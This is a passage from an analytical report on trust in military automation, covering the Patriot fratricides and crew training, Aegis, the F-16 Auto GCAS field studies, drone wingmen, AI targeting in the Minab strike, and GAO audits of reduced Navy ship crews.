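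This is the share of shots that went wrong, not the chance that Patriot would shoot at a passing friendly aircraft. UPI reported that more than 1,000 aircraft a day were flying over Iraq. Suppose 10,000 friendly flights pass within range of a group of batteries, the computer mistakes one flight in 5,000 for a missile, and the enemy fires nine real missiles. If the crews shoot at everything the computer classifies as a missile, they would fire at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. Two of the 11 targets would be friendly, even though each friendly flight had only a 1 in 5,000 chance of being shot at, because missiles are so rare compared with friendly flights. The border classifier had the same low base rate problem.

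Eleven shots are also too few to give a precise error rate. With two errors in 11, the 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run rate is about 2 to 52 percent.

### From over-trust to under-trust

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, required batteries to get specific permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask and get an answer. Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that similar limits were still in force in 2017.

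The rule may have been sensible for those weeks, since the Air Force had just seen Patriot units destroy two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. The restriction also did no visible harm, because Patriot units met no more ballistic missiles in that war. It could have been disastrous against an enemy with many missiles left.

The Air Force's rule also did not distinguish between the conditions in which Patriot had failed and those in which it worked, much as Shaw's students lowered their trust in four drones because of one. The Army still had to staff every battery with the same number of people, but each battery could do much less.

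### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews alert at the right moment. He described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the investigations, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

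The team traced the shootdowns to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The designers had automated what they could and left operators to handle the computer's errors, without establishing that people could do this. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley found that training and procedures never covered this problem, so crews went on believing that the computer would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

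After 1991 the Army used less experienced Patriot crews and trained them less. Its personnel system tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and the air-defence branch encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question".

The remaining training concentrated on what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills", at the expense of "high-level judgment". Drills work well for setting up a launcher, where the same steps give the same result, but in an air battle a crew must notice when the situation differs from the one they practised. Crews could pass every drill and believe they were ready for combat without ever having reason to doubt a symbol on the screen.

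Hawley had warned of trouble in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the war, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. A warning written 11 years earlier is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, which can be fitted to the facts. But Hawley concedes that specialists in this field can predict what kinds of error people will make much better than when or how often. In 1992 Hawley could predict that crews would trust Patriot too much, but not how many aircraft would be lost as a result.

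### The training Hawley recommended

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, wanted the Army to first be "brutally honest" about reliability. They said testers should push the system until it fails and find out why, and instructors should then teach crews when to doubt it. For example, a crew might learn to be more suspicious of a sudden missile track when several radars are operating close together. Lee and See call this specificity, and Hawley and colleagues admit that even well-prepared operators may not manage it.

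The next step is practice on hard cases. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel that also reviewed Patriot's performance, asked for confusing exercises containing "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, add that replaying the events of 2003 would not be enough. Trainees start to recognise an exercise after about three uses, and then learn to beat it instead of learning the job. Crews might also come to think that the failures they had practised were the only ones possible. Likewise, students in the life-support experiments who had seen one kind of failure were no better at catching another.

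Hawley and Mares therefore propose training crews in two stages. Crews first master ordinary air battles, then face increasingly strange ones as a team, with an expert who explains after each decision why it was right or wrong. They distinguish this coached practice from "free play", in which a crew runs through a simulated battle with little supervision and may repeat its mistakes.

All of this takes time, and Hawley and colleagues found that US crews had much less of it than people in comparable jobs:

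| Job | Time from start of training to full qualification |
|---|---:|
| US Patriot officer | As little as 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | As little as 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

They also cite a rule of thumb that a beginner needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert. They equate this with two years of full-time work, but at 40 hours a week and 48 weeks a year it takes about two years and seven months.

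These comparisons show that other organisations prepare people for longer, but not that longer preparation prevents shootdowns. Hawley and colleagues give no error rates for Israeli crews, and the 5,000-hour figure comes from general research on expertise. Still, it is strange to accept the shortest preparation in the table for a system that can kill friendly pilots.

Longer training also reduces manning savings. Suppose every soldier serves for 48 months. One who qualifies after 9 months has 39 left to do the job, while one who qualifies after 31 has 17. To keep 100 qualified operators at work, the army needs about 123 soldiers in the first case and 282 in the second. The real difference would be smaller, because trainees can do other useful work while they learn, as Israeli trainees do. Longer postings would reduce it more. If soldiers served for 96 months, the two figures would be about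 110 and 148.

Keeping people in post is difficult. Hawley and Mares describe one battalion's programme that required new soldiers to pass basic tasks within 90 days, certify as part of a crew within 180 and finish the advanced exercises within 270. They thought its structure was excellent but that it was too short. People the team had interviewed about Patriot training called the standard crew certificate a "learners permit", although a crew that held it could go to war.

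### What the Army changed

The Army accepted the most basic point, that Patriot can be wrong. It added exercises resembling the 2003 incidents, and instructors began teaching crews how to query the system for evidence that supports or contradicts its classification of a track. The Army also added more human oversight of the decisions that lead to a shot.

Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes one change to the controls, a setting called Weapon Safe that prevents the computer from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents. Putting launchers on standby also stops automatic fire, but with Weapon Safe, switching them to "ready" is no longer also an order to shoot. If Hawley's version of the F/A-18 shootdown is correct, Weapon Safe addresses its immediate cause more directly than any lesson about trust. It also gives up some automation, since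 a person must again approve each shot.

The Army resisted the more expensive recommendations. By 2017 it had not substantially lengthened training, and most changes were additions to existing courses. Operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

Hawley's team worked with the Army's air-defence school to demonstrate a better course. They combined stand-alone simulators, new lessons and expert instructors, and tried the course on soldiers from a working Patriot unit. Armed Forces Journal describes the results as positive but gives no scores, and the people who judged the course had helped design it. Units later gained access to the extra simulators. The Army did little to adopt the coached practice, which the team considered the most important part.

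### Testing the retrained crews

In 2006, the Army tested new Patriot software intended to fix many of the problems seen in Iraq. Starting in autumn 2005, Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare. The unit completed its scheduled training events, but individuals and crews did not reach the required standard. Hawley reports that simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" during the test.

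This is discouraging, but it does not show that the recommended training fails, because the unit never received all of it. Hawley also points out that when a test crew is poorly prepared, nobody can tell whether the software or the crew caused a bad result. Test planners made the problem worse by rewriting events to suit what the crews could manage. A fair trial would give the same software to two groups of crews with different training, then test both with surprises neither had seen.

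The Army's procedures also made training problems easier to ignore than technical ones. When a test exposed a fault in the equipment, the programme manager had to produce a plan to fix it. The Army's independent evaluator could report a training problem to the commands responsible but could not require a plan from them. Hawley's team came under heavy pressure to approve the 2006 software on the promise that someone would deal with the remaining problems later.

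The problems persisted for years. By 2011 the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, Michael Gilmore, had concluded from a newer test that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

### How the Navy uses Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis, a similar system used on ships, can also find, identify and fire on targets without human input. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis.

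| | Army Patriot before the 2003 war | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic functions | One mode for identifying tracks and another for engaging them | Several functions that the crew can switch on separately |
| Official preference | Automatic engagement as the default | Decisions by people |
| Identifying a track | Crews tended to accept the computer's label | Several qualified sailors take part, even in an automatic mode |
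| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that parts of the system may fail |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations with much the same technology can either build automation bias into their routines or work against it. The comparison supports Hawley's view that crews learn to over-trust the system from their service as well as from the machine. The Navy's method also uses more people. After 2003 the Army tried to move toward that method with a new command post modelled on the combat centres of Aegis ships, because it no longer thought that "two people inside a van" could safely run an engagement.

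In 1988 the Navy's Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian boats, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one, so teaching them to doubt the system more would not have helped. The Navy spent over ten years studying such decisions and concluded that crews needed practice adapting to unclear situations and working as a team, which is close to what Hawley recommends.

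In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US F/A-18 during operations against the Houthis and nearly hit a second. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some systemic.

The Navy's manuals do not always encourage doubt either. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 manual that warns sailors that IFF equipment may be faulty and advises them to send aircraft to look at a silent contact. But it also tells them to assume the contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives. A Tornado with a broken IFF set could have been shot down under that rule too. The comparison does not count how many friendly aircraft each system tracked safely, so it cannot show which service's approach leads to fewer mistakes.

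### Would better training have saved the aircraft?

The British board listed eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado, and crew training was only part of one of them. The Tornado's IFF set had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. An IFF reply would have prevented the wrong classification and the shot. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

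The battery's main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had a poor picture of what else was flying. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world, including many Iraq did not have. The rules of engagement let the crew fire on the basis of the computer's classification. The people who planned the Tornado's route home had not allowed for the Patriot batteries near it.

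Official statements weighed these factors differently. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's failed IFF and found the Patriot crew had followed procedure. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the board's findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame.

Any of several changes might have saved the Tornado, so it makes no sense to assign training a percentage of the responsibility. If the crew had waited, they would probably have seen the label change, but a working IFF set would have protected the aircraft even with the same crew.

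The F/A-18 case is harder to judge. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who had criticised Patriot's record in the Gulf War, suggested to MIT Technology Review that interference between nearby batteries had created false targets. John Pike, a defence analyst, added that the Army had never trained with so many batteries close together. This training failure had more to do with how the force set up its radars than with how far operators trusted them. Crews had also been keeping launchers on standby for less than two weeks, so they had had little time to learn the dangers of doing so.

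The United States sent 40 Patriot batteries to the war, and their crews came from the same training system. The crews that hit real missiles had also learned to react fast and trust the computer, so training alone cannot explain why two engagements went wrong and nine did not, although it may explain why nobody caught the computer's errors in those two. Investigators cannot measure the effect of training from two shootdowns. They would also need to know how often crews saw a wrong label and correctly held their fire, and whether better-trained crews did so more often.

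The British board, the Army's board and Hawley's team all found fault with the training. They were not fully independent, because the two boards shared information and Hawley's team read the Army's findings, but their agreement makes it likely that training contributed to the shootdowns. The evidence that training was the main cause is much weaker.

### Whether anyone can learn to monitor reliably

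After decades of working on Patriot, Hawley doubts that training can solve the problem. Hawley argues that people are "very poor" at watching an automatic system for long periods and then stepping in correctly, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for such a job.

The war shows how little there is to keep someone monitoring the system alert. All 11 engagements took place in the first two weeks. If the 40 US batteries kept watch around the clock during that time, they fired about once per 1,200 hours of combined watch. They fired at a friendly aircraft about once per 6,700 hours, equivalent to more than nine months of continuous watch by a single battery.

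Loss of attention does not fully explain the Tornado shootdown. The Patriot crew saw the symbol, challenged the aircraft and acted before it reached them. They lacked a good reason to doubt the label, a wider view of the sky and perhaps enough time. Training in judgement could help crews recognise when to doubt a label, even if no course can keep people alert for months.

Hawley sees some hope in high-reliability organisations, such as nuclear submarines and air traffic control centres, which stay wary for years by studying every near miss and giving authority to whoever knows most. Patriot units did not meet that standard in 2017. Air traffic controllers are an imperfect model because they direct aircraft all day, which keeps them more involved than watching a computer would.

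Hawley would keep automatic fire because a crew that insisted on checking every target could be overwhelmed in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once. He objects to using the same mode in a sky full of friendly aircraft and counting on an operator to catch the mistakes. He complains that officials often treat the requirement for human control as met when it means little more than "a warm body" at the console. That person is included in the crew numbers even if they wouldn't have time to stop a wrong shot.

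## How trust has developed around systems in service

Investigators worked out only afterwards how Patriot crews had come to trust their system too much. Researchers studied pilots' trust in the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which can take control of the jet to stop it hitting the ground, while US Air Force units were still getting used to it. They interviewed and surveyed pilots over three years and found that trust rose from moderate at best to very high. The public evidence about drone wingmen and AI agents, which are newer, is much thinner.

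### A machine that takes the controls for a few seconds

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, are concentrating on a target or have passed out in a hard turn. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics cited in *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

Auto GCAS continually predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path meets the ground, the computer waits until the last moment, rolls the jet upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then hands control back. Pilots don't have to do anything, but they can override the manoeuvre or switch the system off. Earlier systems only gave a warning, which an unconscious pilot couldn't respond to.

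The pilot therefore doesn't supervise Auto GCAS the way the soldier in the lead truck supervises a convoy. Relying on it mostly means leaving it switched on. A pilot who trusted it too much would fly more dangerously, believing the computer would always pull the jet up in time.

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of military research slides, records "fierce resistance" from pilots during a development effort dating back to at least 1983. The slides also include the question of why there was reluctance to use automation in the case of a Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed seven Marines and four Louisiana guardsmen.

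The designers responded by ranking their aims. The system should first do no harm, then avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions with the ground. This order makes sense if pilots can turn the system off. Suppose one version would prevent 98 percent of crashes but annoys pilots so much that they switch it off on 30 percent of flights. If crashes are equally likely on every flight, it prevents about 69 percent of them. A more restrained version that would prevent 90 percent, and that pilots always leave on, would save more lives.

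To find out when pilots would accept an automatic pull-up, the developers had them fly toward terrain and pull up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Suppose a jet diving at a hillside must start its pull-up by second 10 to clear the ground, and pilots stop regarding an automatic pull-up as premature at second 8.5. The computer then has 1.5 seconds to act without annoying the pilot or hitting the hill. The developers called this interval the nuisance budget. Earlier projects had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide because a jet at 300 metres may be cruising safely or about to crash.

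Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms contributed most to their trust. The pilots also liked the system's avoidance manoeuvre because it was the one they had learned to fly. Two chevrons on the pilot's display, which move closer together as the jet approaches the point where the computer will act, helped them anticipate the manoeuvre.

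The test pilots had good evidence that the system was reliable. According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force's main fighter organisation, the test programme recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. A system that failed on average once in 560 pull-ups would have only about a 5 percent chance of doing that well, so the true failure rate in the test conditions was probably lower. Ordinary squadrons had not seen those tests and would fly the system in conditions the testers had not chosen.

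### Three years with F-16 pilots

The Air Force began using Auto GCAS in its F-16 fleet in September 2014. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) described the plan for the field study that followed, which included a large survey and visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. Joseph Lyons helped to run the study, and his *Trust Research in AFRL* (2021) summarised what the team found between 2015 and 2018.

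| Year | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Level of trust | Pilots who had experienced an activation |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system and were often confused by it. It made many early errors, and pilots' trust depended on whether they could attribute an error to a known technical cause. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, likewise found that pilots' trust held up partly because they blamed faults on hardware. Instructors can support trust by explaining each failure soon after it happens, but the explanation has to be right, because a pilot who blames every fault on a bad sensor will miss a flaw in the software.

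Units also had different rules. Some always flew with the system off, which looks like under-trust. Others turned it off only for formation flying and for battle damage checks, in which one pilot flies close to another jet to inspect it. That may have been good judgement, because a sudden hard climb is dangerous with another aircraft a few metres away. Lee and See would call this selective use specificity. Counting the hours flown with the system off would not distinguish between the two practices.

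By the second year, pilots knew the system better and found it more predictable, but they had also begun to complain about a new kind of nuisance activation. Trust still rose, so nuisance activations don't always damage it as much as laboratory work on false alarms might suggest. Lyons reports that by the third year a fix was on the way, and pilots understood the problem, could predict it and could do something about it.

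Training changed over the same period. Instructors had pilots practise with a related function, the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which the pilot starts on purpose, so they could feel the manoeuvre without being about to crash. This taught them what the jet would do once the computer acted, but gave them no evidence about whether the computer would detect the ground in time.

Routine also helped. In an account of a student rescued by Auto GCAS, Edwards Air Force Base reports that the squadron briefs its pilots on what the system does and that their checklist includes making sure it is on. The checklist probably increases reliance on the system regardless of what pilots think of it, because switching it off now means departing from procedure.

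### Trusting a system on the strength of stories

Even in the third year, about two-thirds of the pilots had never experienced an activation, yet trust was very high throughout the group. Most pilots must have based their trust on something other than their own experience of an activation.

Lyons points mainly to stories about saves, cases in which the system prevented a crash. An early save strongly boosted trust. The tipping point came when a student pilot passed out during a training flight and the jet recovered by itself. Lyons says the video of the pilot's display became "kind of legendary" among F-16 pilots.

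Trust in the system had to come from stories because saves were too rare for any squadron to learn much from its own. Giardina (2016), in *Performance wing team researches human-machine trust*, counted four saves in the first two years, by which time more than 600 F-16s had the system. If all 600 had carried it from the start, that would be one save per 300 aircraft-years.

A video of a save shows a doubtful pilot that the system can work in a real emergency, which written test results may not convey, but it doesn't show how often the system works. Lockheed Martin's page credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 jets and 13 pilots, while AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 jets and 12 pilots. To calculate a success rate, the Air Force would also need the number of crashes that the system should have prevented but didn't. With 12 saves and 3 such crashes, for example, the rate would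 be 80 percent. The often-repeated figure of 98 percent comes from applying the design to past accidents.

News of successes also spreads more easily than news of failures. A rescued pilot can tell other pilots what happened, and the manufacturer and the Air Force both have reasons to publish the video. Surveys miss the pilots whom the system fails to save. Pilots can learn about nuisance activations from colleagues, but before the study the Air Force knew little about how the system behaved outside tests.

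### Whether very high trust was the right amount

Ho and colleagues concluded from the first-year interviews that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately and kept a healthy scepticism about it. The low rate of interference and the confirmed saves make this conclusion plausible. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) had reached a similar view from the engineers' perspective, finding that the design and testing would encourage well-calibrated trust, but engineers who built a system are not the best judges of how far others should trust it.

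The year-by-year trust ratings show that trust went up, which is an improvement only if it had been too low before. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) analysed survey answers from 142 F-16 pilots and found that those who considered the system useful were much more likely to use it. Its measure of acceptance would also include pilots who used the system recklessly.

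From the beginning, Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots who believed the system would always save them might fly more aggressively or treat it as a combat tool. The chevrons made this easier by showing pilots how close the jet was to automatic recovery. Ho and colleagues then found in the field that the chevrons could change how pilots flew on operations. By the third year, pilots were using them in training and operations for strafing (diving toward a ground target to fire the gun).

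This makes pilots safer if they take the chevrons as a signal to pull out early, but if they use them to dive lower than before, they lose some of the safety margin that the system was meant to add. Flight recorder data could show which is happening, but attitude surveys can't. If pilots' lowest heights on strafing runs stayed the same after the chevrons arrived, the worry was probably misplaced.

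### Other reasons the ratings could have risen

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much each influence contributed. Pilots saw the student's video, practised the recovery manoeuvre, heard about the coming fix and gained experience in the same few years. Air National Guard pilots who flew an older version of the F-16 could have served as a comparison group for some questions, because they were not due to get Auto GCAS until 2020. Researchers could have compared how low the two groups flew, while allowing for differences in experience and missions.

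The samples also shrank, from 142 pilots in the first-year survey to 77 in the third, and ratings can rise when doubters stop answering. As an extreme illustration, suppose that 71 of the original 142 pilots trusted the system and 71 didn't. If 65 of the doubters then dropped out, 71 of the remaining 77 pilots would trust it, and the share who did would rise from 50 to 92 percent without anyone changing their mind. The interviews make an effect that large unlikely, because pilots gave specific reasons for trusting the system more, but a smaller effect could easily be present.

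The system also changed during the study. Giardina explains that Lyons's team passed reports of interference to the developers so that they could improve it, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a test squadron still working on problems found in the field. Some of the rise in trust may therefore have been a correct response to a better system, and the pilots of the first and third years were not rating quite the same thing. Researchers can account for these changes by recording which software each pilot was flying.

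Several of the researchers worked for organisations that had developed the system, including the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. That gave them access to pilots and engineers that outsiders would have struggled to get. They reported problems as well as successes, but a pilot who disliked the system might have been more candid with an outside researcher.

### Building trust in drone wingmen

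The Air Force now wants its fighter pilots to work with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous drones that fly alongside crewed jets and take orders from their pilots. These drones will be harder to learn to trust than Auto GCAS, which does one thing for a few seconds, with a result everyone can see. A drone wingman may have to keep formation, search for radars, jam them and attack targets, and the pilot directing it may never learn whether it made the right choices. Unlike Auto GCAS, it also needs the pilot's attention.

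Losey (2022), in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*, summarises an early argument by Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace research organisation. Penney argued that teamwork with people will matter more to the drones' effectiveness than their weapons or sensors. She wanted operators involved from the start of development and able to learn how the drones should perform in a fight. She also wanted the Air Force to make sure that directing the drones would not overwhelm a pilot. Understanding how a drone should perform is a step toward calibrated trust, because a pilot needs that expectation to judge how well the drone is performing.

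In July 2026, Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, told a Mitchell Institute meeting, "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," and said that experience in the field and in simulations would provide it (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). That same week, he compared machines with human operators and favored the machines (Stassis, 2026, *'Let the AI do it'*). The two positions are compatible if experience first shows that the machines are better.

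The F-16 studies support Kendall's view that trust takes years to develop. Less encouragingly, they also found that most pilots came to trust Auto GCAS through stories that favoured its successes, without experiencing an activation themselves. Drone crews could come to trust their systems in the same way after a few impressive exercises.

Simulation can correct for this because instructors can run hundreds of missions and stage failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for in the air. But a simulated drone behaves as its programmers think the real one will. If they have left out a way the real drone can fail, pilots will practise for hundreds of hours with a machine more reliable than the one they will take to war. Live exercises can expose such gaps, though they offer far fewer runs. Simulation and live exercises are therefore most useful together, with instructors updating the simulator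 after each surprise in the field.

Live experience with autonomous wingmen is starting to build up. Sampson (2026), in *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat makes Farnborough Airshow debut*, reports that the Ghost Bat, a drone Australia has used for experiments in teaming with crewed aircraft, had recently become the first of these wingmen to take part in a multinational, joint operational exercise. Such an exercise can show that crews are able to work with the drone, but it can show whether they trust it the right amount only if someone sets out to measure that.

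Public discussion is mostly about gaining trust. Lyons's simulator study of 13 fighter pilots came closer to measuring calibration, or how well trust matches a system's reliability, because the researchers could see whether the pilots' trust reflected a faulty drone's errors. An exercise could go further by asking pilots to forecast the drone's chance of success at each task, then comparing the forecasts with the results.

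Weather forecasters grade such predictions with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a drone succeeds in 95 percent of patrol tasks and 60 percent of target identifications, and does equal numbers of each. A pilot who forecasts 95 percent for every task scores about 0.21. One who always forecasts the overall average of 77.5 percent scores 0.17, and one who gives the right figure for each kind of task scores 0.14. The first pilot would probably rank highest on a questionnaire about acceptance.

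What pilots learn may also go out of date quickly. Novelly (2026), in *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force’s next robot-wingman*, reports that the Air Force could advance up to six designs in the second round of the programme, whose concept phase might end by May 2027. Pilots who move between designs will need to know which habits to unlearn. They will also need to know this when a familiar drone gets new software, because the drone will look the same.

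### AI agents and counter-drone weapons

The Air Force faces a similar task with AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps toward a goal with little direction. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Airmen can trust an unreliable agent, but permissions limit what it can do however much they trust it. If an agent may draft an order but not send it, a person who reads the draft has a chance to catch errors.

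Some suppliers would like people to step back further over time. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a September 2026 panel where Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, discussed defences against mass drone attacks. Hiatt said that an airman with only seconds to respond has to trust the weapon. In his account, people would at first approve the weapon's actions, and later would start the process but not intervene in it.

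Epirus has a commercial interest in that trust, and Hiatt's main reason for it was that directed-energy weapons, which use beams instead of missiles, can reliably bring drones down. The airman also has to trust the system to identify targets correctly. Patriot's missiles hit the Tornado and the F/A-18 as designed, but the computer had misidentified both aircraft. A course on a beam weapon should therefore treat trust in the beam and trust in target identification separately, with a test record for each.

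### The strike on a school in Minab

The most serious recent allegation of over-trust concerns a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab in February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran. US forces were choosing targets with the help of Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir. Press accounts citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

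The three explanations call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful analyst without AI might have picked the same building. If someone gave a warning and others ignored it, the question is who had the authority to stop the strike. Only the third explanation is directly about trust in a machine, and better training in when to doubt the system would help most if it is correct. All three could be true at once, for example if staff ignored a warning because the system still listed the building as a valid target.

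Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Even if Palantir is right, people may have relied on the software too much. A program can work as designed but give a wrong answer because its information is old, and users may accept that answer without checking it. Palantir has an interest in the outcome, but so do officials, who may find it easier to blame software than a colleague.

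The pace of the campaign makes over-reliance plausible. US forces reportedly hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. But many people may have been checking targets at once, and some may have checked the school days earlier, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking it.

To establish automation bias, investigators would need to know what the system displayed, what other evidence the staff had and whether they looked at it. They would also need to know how often the same staff rejected the system's suggestions on other targets. Staff who had accepted every suggestion may have been approving them without assessing each one, while those who had rejected one in five were exercising judgement, even if they got this target badly wrong.

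## Audits of reduced crews on warships

Drone wingmen are too new to show how much they will reduce staffing. The US Navy has been trying to run warships with fewer sailors since 2001, long enough to compare the promised savings with actual crew numbers and repair bills. It cut crews on ships already in service and designed new ships for far smaller crews than those they replaced. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has followed both efforts for more than twenty years.

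The Navy expected automated systems to take over some of the sailors' work on these ships, although the ships themselves are not autonomous. Its plans depended on the same assumption as the ten-truck convoy, that a few people could safely leave the machines alone for much of the day.

### Cutting crews on existing ships

The Navy called its first effort to reduce crews "optimal manning". The crew is the largest single expense in a ship's life, according to GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003), so even a modest cut looked valuable. GAO reported that between 2001 and 2009, the number of enlisted sailors required on cruisers and destroyers fell by about 20 percent, and the number actually in the crews fell by about 16 percent.

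Because requirements fell faster than crews, a ship could lose sailors and look better staffed. Suppose a destroyer requires 300 sailors and has 270, or 90 percent. If the requirement then falls by 20 percent and the crew by 16 percent, the ship has 227 of the 240 sailors it requires, or about 95 percent, even though it has lost 43 sailors.

In 2010 the Navy concluded that optimal manning, its policy of using smaller crews, had harmed the readiness of its ships, and it began to put sailors back. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that the Navy still spent less on personnel for most types of ship after restoring part of the crews, but that higher maintenance costs offset the saving. The backlog of repairs also grew.

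Smaller crews could plausibly raise repair costs. Sailors do much of a ship's routine upkeep, such as inspecting and lubricating equipment and replacing small parts. If there are too few sailors, this work gets delayed, and a shipyard may later have to fix something worse. The repair costs then fall under a different budget line from the crew savings, perhaps years afterwards.

GAO did not show that this happened. Navy officials blamed the higher maintenance costs on smaller crews, longer deployments and other factors, and the auditors did not separate the effects of each. A study by CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy, lists several other changes from the same years. The Navy merged its repair centres on shore, moved some training from classrooms to computers, and shrank the groups that trained crews afloat. Any of these changes could have left ships in worse condition.

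Optimal manning may therefore have saved money. If maintenance costs would have risen just as much with full crews, cutting the payroll left the Navy better off. Backlogs kept growing after 2010, when crews were getting larger again. Crew size may never have been the main problem, but it is also possible that years of postponed work take years to clear, or that the Navy restored too few sailors. The audit does show that the total cost of running the ships rose during a programme meant to reduce it.

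### A longer workweek and uncounted work in port

Planners eliminated some positions by assuming that each sailor would work longer, rather than by automating the work. GAO's *Military Readiness* reports that the Navy raised its standard workweek from 67 hours to 70 during these years. For a ship that had required 300 sailors, that change alone removes about 13 positions, even though the amount of work is the same.

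GAO later told Congress that the crew cuts of the early 2000s had lacked analytical support. The Navy kept the 70-hour week even after it abandoned optimal manning, according to Navy Times' *Overworked Navy ships still don't have enough sailors, government watchdog report says* (2017). GAO's *Right-Sizing Navy Ship Crews* (2017) cites a Navy study in which sailors worked as much as 20 hours a week more than they were supposed to, not counting training and some other duties.

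Planners also counted only the work done at sea. They had long assumed that a ship has less work in port, so a crew large enough to run it at sea would be large enough in port. The Navy had never tested this assumption. It also overlooked that many sailors are away while the ship is in port, on leave or attending courses.

Suppose a ship with 300 sailors has 20,000 hours of work a week at sea and 15,000 in port. At sea, each sailor works about 67 hours a week. If a third of the crew is away when the ship is in port, the remaining 200 must each work 75 hours, even though there is less work in total.

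### Counting again

In November 2018 the Navy finished a study of how sailors spend their week on board. It then changed its assumptions to allow more time for training and other duties, and told its analysts to count work in port. Under these changes, the analysts raised the required crew of the DDG 51 destroyers by 32 people, or about 10 percent. The requirement for the LPD 17 ships, which carry marines and their landing craft, rose by 23, or about 6 percent.

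In *Navy Readiness* (2021), GAO found that the Navy routinely assigned ships fewer sailors than its own studies required for safe operation. Until 2021, the Navy compared crews with the number of funded positions, which made the gap look smaller. Measured against required positions, the average shortfall in enlisted crews grew from 8 percent in October 2016 to 15 percent in September 2020.

Part of that growth may have come from the recount. A destroyer that requires 320 sailors and has 294 is 8 percent short. If analysts add 32 positions to the requirement, the same crew doing the same work is 16 percent short. An auditor therefore needs to see the three numbers separately to know whether a ship has lost sailors or its planners have become more realistic.

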